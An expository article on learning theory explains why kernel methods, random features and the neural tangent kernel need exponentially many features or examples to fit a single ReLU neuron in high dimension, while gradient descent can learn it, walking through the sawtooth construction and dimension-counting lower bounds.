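# Kernel methods versus neural networks: why a single ReLU neuron is hard for kernels but learnable by gradient descent

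## What are a ReLU neuron, a kernel method and the neural tangent kernel?

A ReLU neuron (short for rectified linear unit) is the function that takes a vector x to max(0, w·x + b). It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Neural networks commonly consist of layers of many such units. A kernel method fits a linear combination of features that are fixed before any labels are used. In 2018 and 2019, several papers proved that gradient descent can train very wide neural networks by showing that such a network behaves almost exactly like a kernel method. Then Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that methods of this kind cannot approximate even one ReLU neuron in d dimensions, in the worst case, unless the number of features or the size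 of their coefficients grows exponentially with d. Gradient descent on a single neuron can learn the same sort of target well, and the kernel account of neural networks doesn't explain why.

### The learning problem

The inputs x have d coordinates, each an independent standard Gaussian variable. A target neuron, with a weight vector v and a bias b that the learner does not know, produces the label y = max(0, v·x + b). From examples of x and y the learner has to produce a predictor N whose population loss is small, where the population loss is the expected squared error

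E[(N(x) − y)²]

over fresh inputs. Since some neuron fits the labels exactly, this is the realizable setting. The term also covers labels with independent noise of mean zero on top.

The target depends on x only through v·x, which is Gaussian with variance ‖v‖². The neuron is zero on one side of the hyperplane v·x + b = 0 and rises with slope ‖v‖ on the other. This hyperplane is at distance |b|/‖v‖ from the origin. When b = 0, it passes through the origin, half of all inputs get the label zero, and a predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of ‖v‖²/2. A loss value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing ‖v‖.

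ReLU has a scaling property that comes up again and again in this subject: for any positive c,

max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z).

Doubling both v and b just doubles the neuron's output. The property also lets a positive factor pass freely between the layers of a network. A two-layer network with m neurons computes

N(x) = a_1·max(0, w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x + b_m),

with hidden weights w_i and output weights a_i. Leave out the biases, and any positive factor in a_i can move inside the maximum and become part of w_i. This is why many proofs set every a_i to +1 or −1 at the start and train only the w_i. As Yehudai and Shamir note, the network can still express the same functions, though training both layers may go faster and may end at a better predictor.

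Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, usually random, and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient of the loss. For one neuron without a bias, with loss ½(max(0, w·x) − y)² on one example, the gradient with respect to w is

(max(0, w·x) − y)·1(w·x ≥ 0)·x.

Here 1(w·x ≥ 0) equals 1 when w·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. (ReLU has no derivative at its kink, but a Gaussian input lands there with probability zero.) The formula is easy to compute but hard to analyse, because the loss is not a convex function of w. The usual guarantee that gradient descent reaches the lowest point therefore does not apply. For a single neuron with Gaussian inputs, there are proofs that gradient descent works anyway. Most of them leave out the bias, which Yehudai and Shamir believed to be no real obstacle.

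### Features drawn before the labels

One way around the non-convexity is not to train the hidden weights at all. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* sets out the recipe. Draw the hidden weights at random from some distribution, leave them alone from then on, pass every input through the resulting functions f_1, …, f_r, and fit only the coefficients u_i of

f(x) = u_1·f_1(x) + … + u_r·f_r(x).

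With squared loss, this last step is ordinary least squares. The functions f_i are random features. They can be as complicated as we like, even deep networks with random weights, as long as we choose them without using the labels. The perceptron machines of the 1950s already had a bottom layer of randomly connected units.

*Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* compares this method with AdaBoost, which uses the labels to pick features one at a time. On three classification datasets, the method needed more features than AdaBoost to reach a similar accuracy, but it ran ten to a thousand times faster because drawing features at random takes so little computation. Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2019) proved in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that enough random ReLU features can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely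 as one wants. The result does not specify how many features are needed, and the dispute over single neurons is entirely about that number.

### A kernel predictor, and one worked by hand

A kernel is a function k(x, x') that measures how similar two inputs are. It equals an inner product φ(x)·φ(x') for some list of features φ, which may be infinitely long. A kernel method fits a linear predictor f(x) = θ·φ(x) in those features, and it can do so without computing them explicitly.

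To see how, start gradient descent at θ = 0 with n training examples and squared loss. The gradient is the sum of (f(x_i) − y_i)·φ(x_i) over the examples. Every step therefore adds some multiple of φ(x_1), some multiple of φ(x_2), and so on, and nothing else. However long training runs, θ has the form u_1·φ(x_1) + … + u_n·φ(x_n). Taking the inner product with φ(x) gives

f(x) = u_1·k(x_1, x) + … + u_n·k(x_n, x),

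and now φ has dropped out. Only values of k remain.

Such a predictor can be highly nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the coefficients u_i, which are all that training adjusts. The features are the functions x → k(x_i, x), one for each training input, and the labels affect only the coefficients. The features depend on the training inputs, but these are standard Gaussian whatever the target neuron is, so without their labels they carry no information about v. This is why Yehudai and Shamir could treat kernel methods as a case of random features, in which drawing the features amounts to drawing the training set.

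Here is a small example in one dimension. Take the kernel k(x, x') = (1 + x·x')² and let the target be max(0, x). The training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, so the labels are 0, 0 and 1. To fit them exactly, the coefficients must satisfy

4u_1 + u_2 = 0,
u_1 + u_2 + u_3 = 0,
u_2 + 4u_3 = 1.

The numbers on the left are kernel values, for instance k(−1, −1) = 4 and k(−1, 1) = 0. The solution is u_1 = 1/8, u_2 = −1/2, u_3 = 3/8, and multiplying out the squares gives

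f(x) = (1 − x)²/8 − 1/2 + 3(1 + x)²/8 = (x + x²)/2.

This parabola passes through all three training points, but at x = 2 it gives 3 where the neuron gives 2, and at x = −2 it gives 1 where the neuron gives 0. More data would change the parabola but could never give it a kink, because this kernel's features are 1, x and x² (up to constants) and every predictor it can produce is a linear combination of them. A different kernel might do better here, but we would have to choose it before fitting the data.

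If k(x, x') is the average of ψ(x; w)·ψ(x'; w) over random w, then a finite number of draws of w gives a list of explicit features, called random features, whose inner products approximate k. Rahimi and Recht originally used this approximation in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* to avoid computing k for every pair of points in a large dataset. On a dataset of 522,000 examples of forest cover, their random features reached the same 2.2% error as an exact kernel machine, in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours.

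### The kernel of a network

A neural network is not linear in its weights. Near any given setting of the weights, though, a differentiable function is almost linear. Write f_θ(x) for the output of a network with weights θ, and let θ_0 be the random weights at initialization. The first-order Taylor expansion is

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ0(x) + (θ − θ_0)·∇f_θ0(x),

where ∇ collects the derivatives with respect to all the weights. Look at the right-hand side as a function of θ. The input enters through the vector ∇f_θ0(x), which has one entry per weight and which does not change once θ_0 has its value. The part that training moves, θ − θ_0, enters linearly. This is a linear model with fixed features, and its kernel is

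k(x, x') = ∇f_θ0(x)·∇f_θ0(x').

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel under that name, which is usually shortened to NTK. Definitions differ slightly between papers. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) includes the initial output f_θ0(x) as an extra feature, which makes no difference when that output is zero for every input.

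For a two-layer ReLU network the features come out explicitly. Take the network without biases,

N(x) = (1/√m)·(a_1·max(0, w_1·x) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x)),

set each a_i to +1 or −1, and train only the first layer. Since max(0, z) = z·1(z ≥ 0), the derivative with respect to the j-th coordinate of w_i is

(a_i/√m)·x_j·1(w_i·x ≥ 0).

Apart from the constant in front, the NTK features are the functions x_j·1(w_i·x ≥ 0), with w_i fixed at its random initial value. There are m·d of them, one for each pair of a neuron i and an input coordinate j. Each feature equals x_j on one side of a random hyperplane through the origin and zero on the other. Training the linear model changes the coefficients of these features but not the hyperplanes.

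The scaling property makes the picture tidier still. The initial output is itself a combination of these features, so one can add it to the Taylor term and get

(1/√m)·(a_1·(w_1·x)·1(w_1⁰·x ≥ 0) + … + a_m·(w_m·x)·1(w_m⁰·x ≥ 0)),

where w_i⁰ is the initial value and w_i the trained one. This is the original network with its gates frozen. For any given neuron and input the approximation is exact if w_i·x and w_i⁰·x have the same sign, and it goes wrong only if training has flipped the sign. Training the output weights as well would add the plain random ReLU features max(0, w_i⁰·x) to the list, but each of those is already a weighted sum of the gated coordinates, so the linear model could express nothing new.

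The kernel is the inner product of the features for x and x', which equals x·x' times the share of neurons whose gates are open for both inputs. With Gaussian initial weights and large m, that share tends to (π − α)/(2π), where α is the angle between x and x', so the kernel does not depend on the vector v. For two unit vectors, the kernel is 1/2 if they coincide, 1/6 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are perpendicular.

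In one dimension this does no harm. The only possible gates are x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, so as soon as one initial weight is positive, the list contains x·1(x ≥ 0), which is the neuron max(0, x) itself. But in high dimension d, a random w_i is nearly perpendicular to any given v, with a cosine of order 1/√d, so its gate agrees with the target neuron's gate on about half of the inputs, roughly what chance would give.

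### Why theorists turned to it

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) coined the term "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* for training in which the weights move so little that the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation at initialization. The features then stay as they were randomly initialized, and gradient descent on the network amounts to linear regression on them.

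Lazy training appealed to theorists because it offered an explanation for why gradient descent brings large networks to zero training error, even when the true labels are replaced with random ones. A network with far more weights than training examples can be expected to have some setting of the weights that fits the data, but it is surprising that gradient descent finds one, since the loss is neither convex nor smooth. If training is lazy, most of this difficulty goes away, because least squares in a linear model is convex and has long been well understood.

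In June 2018, Jacot and colleagues showed that as the layers of a network become infinitely wide, its NTK stops depending on the random initial weights and stays constant throughout training. Training then converges if the kernel is positive definite, which they proved for inputs on a sphere and networks with at least one hidden layer. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU, although they thought this assumption was not essential.

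Four months later Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, gave a proof for the two-layer ReLU network above at finite width. They followed the network's predictions on the n training inputs instead of its weights. Let p be the vector of predictions and y the vector of labels. With very small steps, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = H(t)·(y − p),

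where H(t) is the n × n matrix of tangent-kernel values at time t. If the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ/2 for some positive λ, the squared training error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt). At initialization and in the limit of infinite width the smallest eigenvalue is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel, and λ denotes that value. What remains is to show that training does not spoil it.

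In a network of width m, the factor 1/√m makes each weight vector's gradient small, so the vector moves a distance of only order 1/√m over the whole of training. The output still changes by a useful amount because the m small movements add up. A weight vector that moves a distance R can flip its gate on a unit-length input x only if w·x began within R of zero, which has probability below about 0.8·R for a Gaussian w. So in a wide network few gates flip, and H(t) stays close to H(0). The error therefore keeps falling exponentially, which in turn keeps the total movement small.

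The proof works once the number of neurons, m, is of order n⁶/λ⁴, with a further factor for the allowed probability of failure. For a thousand training examples, n⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ neurons, far too many to build in practice. Du and colleagues used the crudest probability bounds available to keep the proof clean, and expected better bounds to lower the number. In their simulations, with 1,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, fewer gates flipped and the weights moved less as the network got wider, as predicted.

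In November 2018, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song extended the approach to deep ReLU networks in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. The width they required is polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. At this width, both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, drive the training error to zero in polynomially many steps. They also proved that a network of this finite width agrees with its NTK up to a small error when its weights are close enough to their initial values. They admitted that their polynomials were large and might not apply to networks of practical size.

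These theorems all concern training error and hold for any bounded labels. Du and colleagues used random labels unrelated to the inputs in their simulations, so a network could fit the labels but had no relationship to learn. Allen-Zhu and colleagues could say that a network in their regime generalizes to new inputs at least as well as its NTK, because it behaves like the NTK. This similarity also limits what the network can learn, and they pointed to their later work on three-layer networks that learn functions no kernel method can learn equally well.

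Yehudai and Shamir objected that an NTK-based proof can only account for targets that random features can learn. Malach and colleagues later asked, "Can all the success of deep learning be explained using the NTK?" A single ReLU neuron is a good test of how much such proofs leave out. Its labels depend on one direction in the input space and one threshold, where the output changes from zero to linear. A learner that can adjust where its own neuron becomes active has only d weights and a bias to find.

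## Why can no fixed set of features capture every ReLU neuron?

Once the features are fixed, training can only produce linear combinations of them, and the target may lie far from every such combination. Yehudai and Shamir warm up with a case that needs nothing but geometry. Drop the ReLU, so that the target is the linear function w*·x with ‖w*‖ = 1. Let the features be w_1·x, …, w_r·x, where the directions w_i are independent draws from any distribution that favours no direction. For standard Gaussian inputs, the squared error is

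E[(u_1·(w_1·x) + … + u_r·(w_r·x) − w*·x)²] = ‖u_1·w_1 + … + u_r·w_r − w*‖².

The best coefficients project w* onto the span of the random directions, leaving an error equal to the squared length of the part of w* perpendicular to that span. A random r-dimensional subspace contains, on average, a fraction r/d of any given vector's squared length, so with d/2 directions the average error is 1/2. Proposition 4.1 of the paper shows that with d/2 directions or fewer, the error is at least 1/4 for every choice of coefficients, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in d.

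Random features therefore need a number of directions proportional to d to match a single adjustable one. This number is small because linear functions of x form a space of only d dimensions, so d random directions span all of it and the error drops to zero. ReLU neurons with different weight vectors span a far larger space, and the number of random features needed grows exponentially with d.

### The two theorems

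For functions f and g of a Gaussian input x, the correlation is ⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x)·g(x)], and the squared norm of f is ‖f‖² = E[f(x)²]. Two functions are orthogonal if their correlation is zero.

Theorem 4.2 assumes almost nothing about the features. Take any family of functions of x with norms of at most exp(c_2·d), and any rule for drawing a list f_1, …, f_r from it at random. Then, once d is above some constant, there are a weight vector w* with ‖w*‖ = d³ and a bias b* with |b*| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1 for which the following holds with probability at least 1 − r·exp(−c_3·d) over the draw. If any coefficients achieve

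E[(u_1·f_1(x) + … + u_r·f_r(x) − max(0, w*·x + b*))²] ≤ 1/50,

then

r·max|u_i| ≥ exp(c_3·d)/(200d⁴).

Here c_2 and c_3 are positive constants that do not depend on d or the features. A fit this good is a strict requirement for a neuron whose outputs are typically of size d³, and achieving it takes exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients.

The rule for drawing features is fixed first, then the hard neuron is chosen, and then the features are drawn. The hard neuron has to depend on the rule, because a rule could include any given neuron as a feature, which would make that neuron trivial to fit. The theorem therefore guarantees only that some other neuron is hard to fit.

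Theorem 4.1 gives a stronger result for features with more structure. Let W be a matrix with d columns whose rows are random unit vectors, and let every feature have the form f_i(Wx), where the f_i are any functions satisfying the same norm bound. Then there is a bias b* with |b*| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1 such that the same conclusion holds for every w* of norm d³. The paper states the probability as 1 − exp(−c_3·d), but the proof gives 1 − r·exp(−c_3·d). The difference is harmless because the weaker guarantee becomes trivial only when r is exponential in d.

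Theorem 4.1 covers two-layer networks with random hidden weights, where f_i(Wx) = max(0, w_i·x). It also covers deeper random networks whose first layer is a random linear map of this kind. It does not cover the NTK features x_j·1(w_i·x ≥ 0), because the coordinate x_j is not in general a function of Wx. Theorem 4.2 covers these features, with r = m·d for a network of m neurons, and kernel predictors, with r equal to the number of training examples.

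### A wave made of ReLUs

One cannot prove these theorems by showing that a ReLU neuron is nearly orthogonal to every feature, because it isn't. No neuron's output is ever negative, so every neuron correlates with the constant function, and two neurons correlate with each other unless they are never active on the same input. Yehudai and Shamir get round this by adding up many ReLUs so that the common part cancels. With a = 6d² + 1, they define

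ψ(z) = max(0, z + a) − 2·max(0, z + a − 2) + 2·max(0, z + a − 4) − … − 2·max(0, z − a) − 1.

To the left of −a, every ReLU is zero and ψ equals −1. At −a the first ReLU switches on and ψ rises with slope 1. Two units later the next ReLU switches on with coefficient −2, which changes the slope to −1, and two units after that a coefficient of +2 returns it to 1. The result is a sawtooth between −1 and 1 with period 4. For a = 5, ψ equals −1 at z = −5, −1 and 3, and equals 1 at z = −3, 1 and 5. Between −a and a the function is odd, so ψ(−z) = −ψ(z). Building it takes 6d² + 2 ReLUs and one constant.

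Applying ψ to a weighted sum of the inputs gives ψ_w(x) = ψ(w·x), with ‖w‖ = d. This function oscillates along the direction w and is constant in every perpendicular direction. Since w·x has standard deviation d, it ranges over many periods of the wave, so ‖ψ_w‖² is very close to 1/3, the mean square of a zigzag between −1 and 1. The proof only needs it to be at least 1/6. The wave stops at ±a, but these points are about 6d standard deviations from the mean, and inputs beyond them are too rare to matter.

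The property that drives the proof is that, for any fixed function f and a direction w drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius d,

E_w[⟨f, ψ_w⟩²] ≤ 20·‖f‖²·exp(−cd).

Any feature fixed in advance has almost no correlation with a sawtooth in a random direction. Yehudai and Shamir derive this from a lemma about periodic functions in general, which Shamir (2016) proved by Fourier analysis in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*.

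For the sawtooth, a direct calculation shows where the exponential comes from. Continued without end, the zigzag is a sum of sine waves sin(πkz/2) over odd k, with coefficients whose absolute values add up to 1. For two such waves along directions w and w', Gaussian inputs give

E[sin(πk·w·x/2)·sin(πl·w'·x/2)] = ½·exp(−π²‖kw − lw'‖²/8) − ½·exp(−π²‖kw + lw'‖²/8).

If the angle between w and w' is between 60 and 120 degrees, then kw − lw' and kw + lw' both have length at least d for all k and l. The correlation of ψ_w and ψ_w' is then at most about exp(−π²d²/8). The angle between two random directions falls outside this range with probability at most 2·exp(−d/8), so in high dimension we can pick exponentially many directions whose sawtooths are all nearly orthogonal to one another.

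A single function cannot correlate well with many orthogonal functions at once. If g_1, …, g_N are orthogonal and have norm 1, Bessel's inequality gives

⟨f, g_1⟩² + … + ⟨f, g_N⟩² ≤ ‖f‖²,

so the average squared correlation is at most ‖f‖²/N. With N exponential in d, the average is exponentially small. Shamir points out that parity functions on bits (whether an even or odd number of certain bits are set) are hard to learn for the same reason.

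### From the wave to one hard neuron

If a random list of features obeys the norm bound, with c_2 small compared with c, then each feature's correlation with ψ_w, averaged over w, is exponentially small even after allowing for the feature's size. We can also average over the draw of the features and apply Markov's inequality to find one vector w* of length d such that, with probability at least 1 − r·exp(−c_3·d), all r features satisfy |⟨f_i, ψ_w*⟩| ≤ exp(−c_3·d).

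Now try to fit this sawtooth with coefficients U_1, …, U_r. Expand the square and drop the squared norm of the fit, which is never negative:

‖U_1·f_1 + … + U_r·f_r − ψ_w*‖² ≥ 1/6 − 2r·max|U_i|·exp(−c_3·d).

Unless r or the coefficients are exponentially large, the error stays close to 1/6 or above.

The sawtooth, though, is a sum of ReLUs. Suppose that the features could fit every one of these ReLUs with squared error at most ε. Multiply each fit by the coefficient with which its ReLU enters the sawtooth, add up the results, and the sum is a fit to the whole sawtooth with the same features. (The constant −1 needs a constant feature, which is of no other help because an odd function is orthogonal to constants.) Each single fit is off by at most √ε in norm, and the absolute values of the sawtooth's coefficients add up to 1 + 2a = 12d² + 3. By the triangle inequality,

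‖combined fit − ψ_w*‖² ≤ (12d² + 3)²·ε,

or about 144d⁴ε.

The paper's corresponding inequality (11) has 16ε²a² on the right, which is about 576d⁴ε². For small ε this is much less than the triangle inequality gives, because the paper uses bounds on squared norms where it should add norms. The proof still works after correcting this, but with different constants. With ε = 1/(1728d⁴), the combined fit has squared error of about 1/12. The lower bound is 1/6 minus the term with the coefficients, so that term must be at least about 1/12. Each U_i is at most (12d² + 3) times the largest coefficient in the single fits. Hence at least one ReLU in the sawtooth has no fit with error ε unless r·max|u_i| is at least about exp(c_3·d)/(288d²).

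The last step is to multiply the hard ReLU and its fit by d². The weight vector then has norm d³, the bias is at most 6d⁴ + d² in absolute value, and the squared error grows by a factor of d⁴ to 1/1728. The coefficients grow too, so r·max|u_i| must be at least about exp(c_3·d)/288, which is more than the theorem requires. At norm d³, the argument therefore proves the theorem with a squared error near 1/1700 instead of 1/50, and with a very slightly larger range of biases. Raising the norm to about 6d³ gives the theorem with the original 1/50.

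The numbers differ between versions of the Yehudai and Shamir paper. The conference version has norm d² and biases up to 6d³ + 1, and it relies on the claim that ‖ψ_w‖² is at least d, which cannot be right for a function that stays between −1 and 1 on all but a negligible share of inputs. The revised version lowers this bound to 1/6 and raises the norm to d³ in the theorems, although its introduction still gives d². Pritish Kamath spotted a bug in a previous version, according to the acknowledgements. These changes affect only polynomial factors, and the exponential dependence on d remains.

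The argument so far proves Theorem 4.2. It gives a single direction w* and shows that the neuron is hard to fit for at least one of roughly 6d² biases, without identifying which one. For features of the form f_i(Wx), the result extends to any other vector of the same length, because that vector is a rotated copy of w*. Rotating the inputs as well leaves their Gaussian distribution unchanged. In the features, this rotates the rows of W, which leaves the distribution of W unchanged. A neuron in the new direction is therefore exactly as hard to fit as the one in the old direction with the same bias, which proves Theorem 4.1.

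### Why the same trick does not defeat gradient descent

The step from the sawtooth to the neuron uses only linearity. If a set of features can fit each part of a sum, it can also fit the sum. A sawtooth is a weighted sum of ReLUs, so a linear method that could fit every ReLU could also fit every sawtooth, which no linear method of reasonable size can do.

Gradient descent on a single neuron has no such property. It may learn each ReLU in the sawtooth separately and still be unable to learn the sawtooth. Shamir proved in a 2016 paper that functions of the form ψ(w·x) with ψ periodic are generally hard for gradient-based methods, even with Gaussian inputs. Nearly everywhere, the gradient of the loss contains almost no information about w. The loss can be nearly flat until the weights are already very close to the solution, so gradient descent can fail even without bad local minima.

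So the sawtooth is hard for both kinds of learner, but only the linear learner's difficulty carries over to at least one of the ReLUs that make up the sawtooth.

### Counting dimensions instead of bounding coefficients

Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 do not rule out approximating the target with a moderate number of features and enormous coefficients, because the proof bounds the target's correlation with one feature at a time. For example, the two features h and h + exp(−d)·ψ_w, where h is orthogonal to ψ_w, each have at most a tiny correlation with ψ_w, yet their difference times exp(d) is exactly ψ_w.

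Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that the restriction on the coefficients was unnecessary. They also argued that exponentially large coefficients would be of little use in practice. In existing analyses of stochastic gradient descent, the number of steps grows polynomially with the norm of the solution, so an exponentially large solution would take exponentially many steps. Numbers that large can also overflow ordinary floating-point formats.

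Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, proved the conjecture by counting dimensions. The core of the argument is short. Take N orthogonal targets g_1, …, g_N, each of norm 1, and any p features. The features span a space V of at most p dimensions. The best fit to g_i within V is its projection onto V, whose squared norm is the fraction of g_i that the features capture. Choose orthogonal functions e_1, …, e_q of norm 1 that span V, with q ≤ p. The captured fraction of g_i is

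⟨e_1, g_i⟩² + … + ⟨e_q, g_i⟩².

When we sum this over all N targets, the terms for each e_j add up to at most ‖e_j‖² = 1 by Bessel's inequality, so the total is at most q. On average, p features therefore capture at most a fraction p/N of a target, and the average squared error is at least 1 − p/N.

The proof doesn't depend on the coefficients, because the projection already gives the lowest error that any coefficients can achieve. The size of the features doesn't matter either, since rescaling them leaves V unchanged. If the features are random, the bound holds for every draw and so for the average over draws, which means some target has an expected error of at least 1 − p/N.

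Parities show how severe this is. The inputs are strings of 20 bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each subset S of the positions defines a parity function, the product of the bits in S. The product of two different parities is a parity over a non-empty set, which averages to zero, so all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 parities are orthogonal. Kamath and colleagues define squared loss with a factor of ½, so a loss of 0.1 means a squared error of 0.2. To reach that loss on every parity, p must satisfy 1 − p/N ≤ 0.2, so p ≥ 0.8·1,048,576, which is more than 838,860 features. Fitting every parity even roughly therefore takes at least 80% as many features as storing any function as a table, with one feature for each possible input.

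The argument is older than the dispute about neural networks. Barron used the basic idea in 1993 to bound how well any space of a given dimension can approximate a class of functions. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) cites this earlier use and gives a short linear-algebra version of the argument.

### Targets that are only nearly orthogonal

Sawtooths in different directions are not exactly orthogonal, so the count needs some slack. Kamath and colleagues build it into a general theorem. For a class of target functions and a fixed input distribution, let p be the smallest number of features for which some random choice of features achieves an expected loss of at most ε on each target in the class, with the best coefficients for that target. (Their name for this p is the probabilistic distributional dimension complexity.) Pick t targets of norm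 1 and form the t × t matrix of their correlations. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is at least λ, with 2ε < λ ≤ 1, Theorem 19 gives

p ≥ (1 − 2ε/λ)·t.

To prove this, let the t targets be the rows of a matrix M and their fits the rows of a matrix A. Each fit is a combination of p features, so A has rank at most p, and there are t − p perpendicular combinations of rows for which A gives zero. On each of them, the error M − A equals M, with squared length at least λ, so the total squared error is at least (t − p)·λ. An average loss of ε allows a total of only 2εt, and rearranging gives the bound. For orthogonal targets, λ equals 1 and the theorem reduces to the count above. The bound then requires no features at ε = 1/2, because always predicting zero has that loss on a target of norm 1.

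Eigenvalues are awkward to check, and Corollary 20 replaces them by pairwise correlations. The statistical query dimension of a class is the largest t for which the class contains t functions of norm 1 whose correlations with one another are all at most 1/(2t) in size. The name comes from the study of learners that see approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples. In the correlation matrix of such functions, the off-diagonal entries in any row add up to less than 1/2, which forces every eigenvalue to be at least 1/2. Setting λ = 1/2 in Theorem 19 gives

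p ≥ (1 − 4ε)·(statistical query dimension).

When the targets are far from orthogonal, the bound based on the smallest eigenvalue can be useless. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) contains a variant that uses the largest eigenvalue and gives better results in such cases.

All these bounds allow for approximation and for randomness in the features. Older work on the limits of kernels mostly bounded the number of features needed to represent every function in a class exactly, which can wrongly suggest that random features fail. For example, Kamath and colleagues describe a class of classification rules on n bits for which exact representation takes at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/4))) features, where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Yet only on the order of n⁴/ε random features are enough to classify all but a fraction ε of the inputs correctly.

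### The bound for ReLU neurons

Example 2 in section 4.1.1 of the paper applies Corollary 20 to neurons, and Theorem 21 gives the exact statement. It covers standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions and the class of all ReLU neurons with ‖w‖ ≤ W and |b| ≤ B. For some W = O(d³) and B = O(d⁴), this class needs at least exp(Ω(d)) features for every ε < 1/4. The bound holds however large the coefficients and the norms of the features are.

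The proof starts with sawtooths in many random directions. Kamath and colleagues change the last coefficient from −2 to −1, so that the wave stays at 1 to the right of a instead of falling away. The calculation above gives a rough count. Among ½·exp(d/16) random directions, the expected number of pairs with an angle outside 60 to 120 degrees is below 1, so some set of that many directions has no such pair. Its sawtooths, rescaled to norm 1, easily satisfy the condition on correlations. There are more than 10²⁶ of them at d = 1,000, but only about 260 at d = 100. Far more directions would fit, because sawtooths become practically orthogonal at angles much smaller than 60 degrees.

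The proof then moves from sawtooths to single neurons much as before. If p features reach a certain loss on every neuron, they reach at most (12d² + 6)² times that loss on every sawtooth. Inequality (11) of the earlier paper is wrong at this step. Scaling the neurons up by a factor of 12d² + 6 beforehand removes the extra factor in the loss and, after some rounding up, gives W = 14d³ and B = 98d⁴.

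Like Theorem 4.2, Theorem 21 guarantees only that some neuron in the class is hard, and which one may depend on the features. In the NTK of a two-layer network with Gaussian initial weights, the features for neuron i span all functions of the form (v·x)·1(w_i·x ≥ 0), so rotating the inputs only replaces the random w_i with other vectors from the same distribution. The expected error of the best fit to a target neuron therefore depends on its bias and the norm of its weight vector but not on its direction, so if a neuron is hard in one direction, it is hard in every direction. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) uses a similar symmetry in a related problem. A counting argument shows that most functions in a large orthogonal family are hard for random ReLU features but does not identify a specific one, and symmetry then gives a lower bound for one explicit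 function.

### Why the bound also limits the number of examples

Theorem 15 of Kamath and colleagues shows that a kernel method needs at least p training examples, where p is the smallest number of features defined above. A lower bound on p therefore also limits the many kernels that have infinitely many features.

A kernel method trained on n examples can use only n of its dimensions. Gradient descent from θ = 0 only adds multiples of φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n) to θ, so θ stays in their span. With other training methods, θ could also have a part perpendicular to this span. That part does not affect predictions on the training inputs, so it makes θ longer without reducing the training error. A method that favors a small training error and a short θ therefore sets this part to zero. So training on n inputs amounts to fitting n random features, and if the method reaches loss ε on every target in the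 class, then n ≥ p.

Together with Theorem 21, this means that any kernel method needs exp(Ω(d)) examples to learn every ReLU neuron in the class to a loss below 1/4. This holds whether the method minimizes the error under a limit on the norm, adds a penalty on the norm, or picks the shortest θ that fits the data exactly. Choosing the training inputs cleverly would not help either, because, as *The merged-staircase property* notes, the counting argument works for any n points, as long as the choice does not depend on the labels.

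The argument depends on how the size of θ is measured. It fails if the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of the sum of their squares, because removing the perpendicular part may then increase the penalty. Kamath and colleagues observe that a method with this penalty can learn any finite class, given one feature for each function in it. They do not count it as a kernel method because it would have to search explicitly through a list of features as long as the class itself, which is little different from searching the class directly.

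The lower bounds also depend on using squared loss. The paper's best bound for classification, where only the sign of the prediction counts, is much weaker. It concerns a learner that must find out which one of n input bits is the label. A direct method needs on the order of log n examples, whereas linear and kernel methods need a number proportional to n to reach any error rate below one half. This is exponentially more than the direct method needs, but still only proportional to the number of bits in a single input. Kamath and colleagues show that proving a classification bound comparable to the one for parities or ReLU neurons, for any explicitly described class, would also prove that certain simple circuits (two layers of threshold gates) must be very large to compute some explicit function. In 2020, the best lower bound on the size of such circuits for a function of n bits was of order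 n^1.5, up to logarithmic factors. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this may be why work on the advantage of deep learning over kernels had concentrated on regression with squared loss.

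## Which neurons are hard for kernels, and at what accuracy?

The hard neuron in the theorems of Yehudai and Shamir has a weight vector of length d³, and the theorems cover fits with a squared error of at most 1/50. In 100 dimensions, the weighted sum inside such a neuron has a standard deviation of a million. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c > 0, dividing the weights, the bias and the fit by d³ gives an equivalent problem with a weight vector of length 1. The exponential lower bound then applies to fits with a squared error of at most 1/(50d⁶), which is 2·10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. For comparison, always predicting zero has a squared error of 1/2 on a neuron of unit norm without a bias.

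Remark 4.2 of the same paper gives the general trade-off between the neuron's norm and the error. For any positive α, it covers a neuron of norm αd, with a bias of at most 6αd² + 1 in absolute value, and root-mean-square errors up to α/(50d²). (The theorems bound the squared error instead.) Setting α = 1/d gives a neuron of unit norm and a squared error of 1/(2500d⁶). This is stricter than 1/(50d⁶), but the proof supports it even after the correction to inequality (11). Theorem 21 of Kamath and colleagues covers squared errors just below 1/2 at norms up to 14d³, which rescales to 1/(392d⁶) at unit norm. All these proofs therefore concern either extremely accurate fits or neurons with very large weights.

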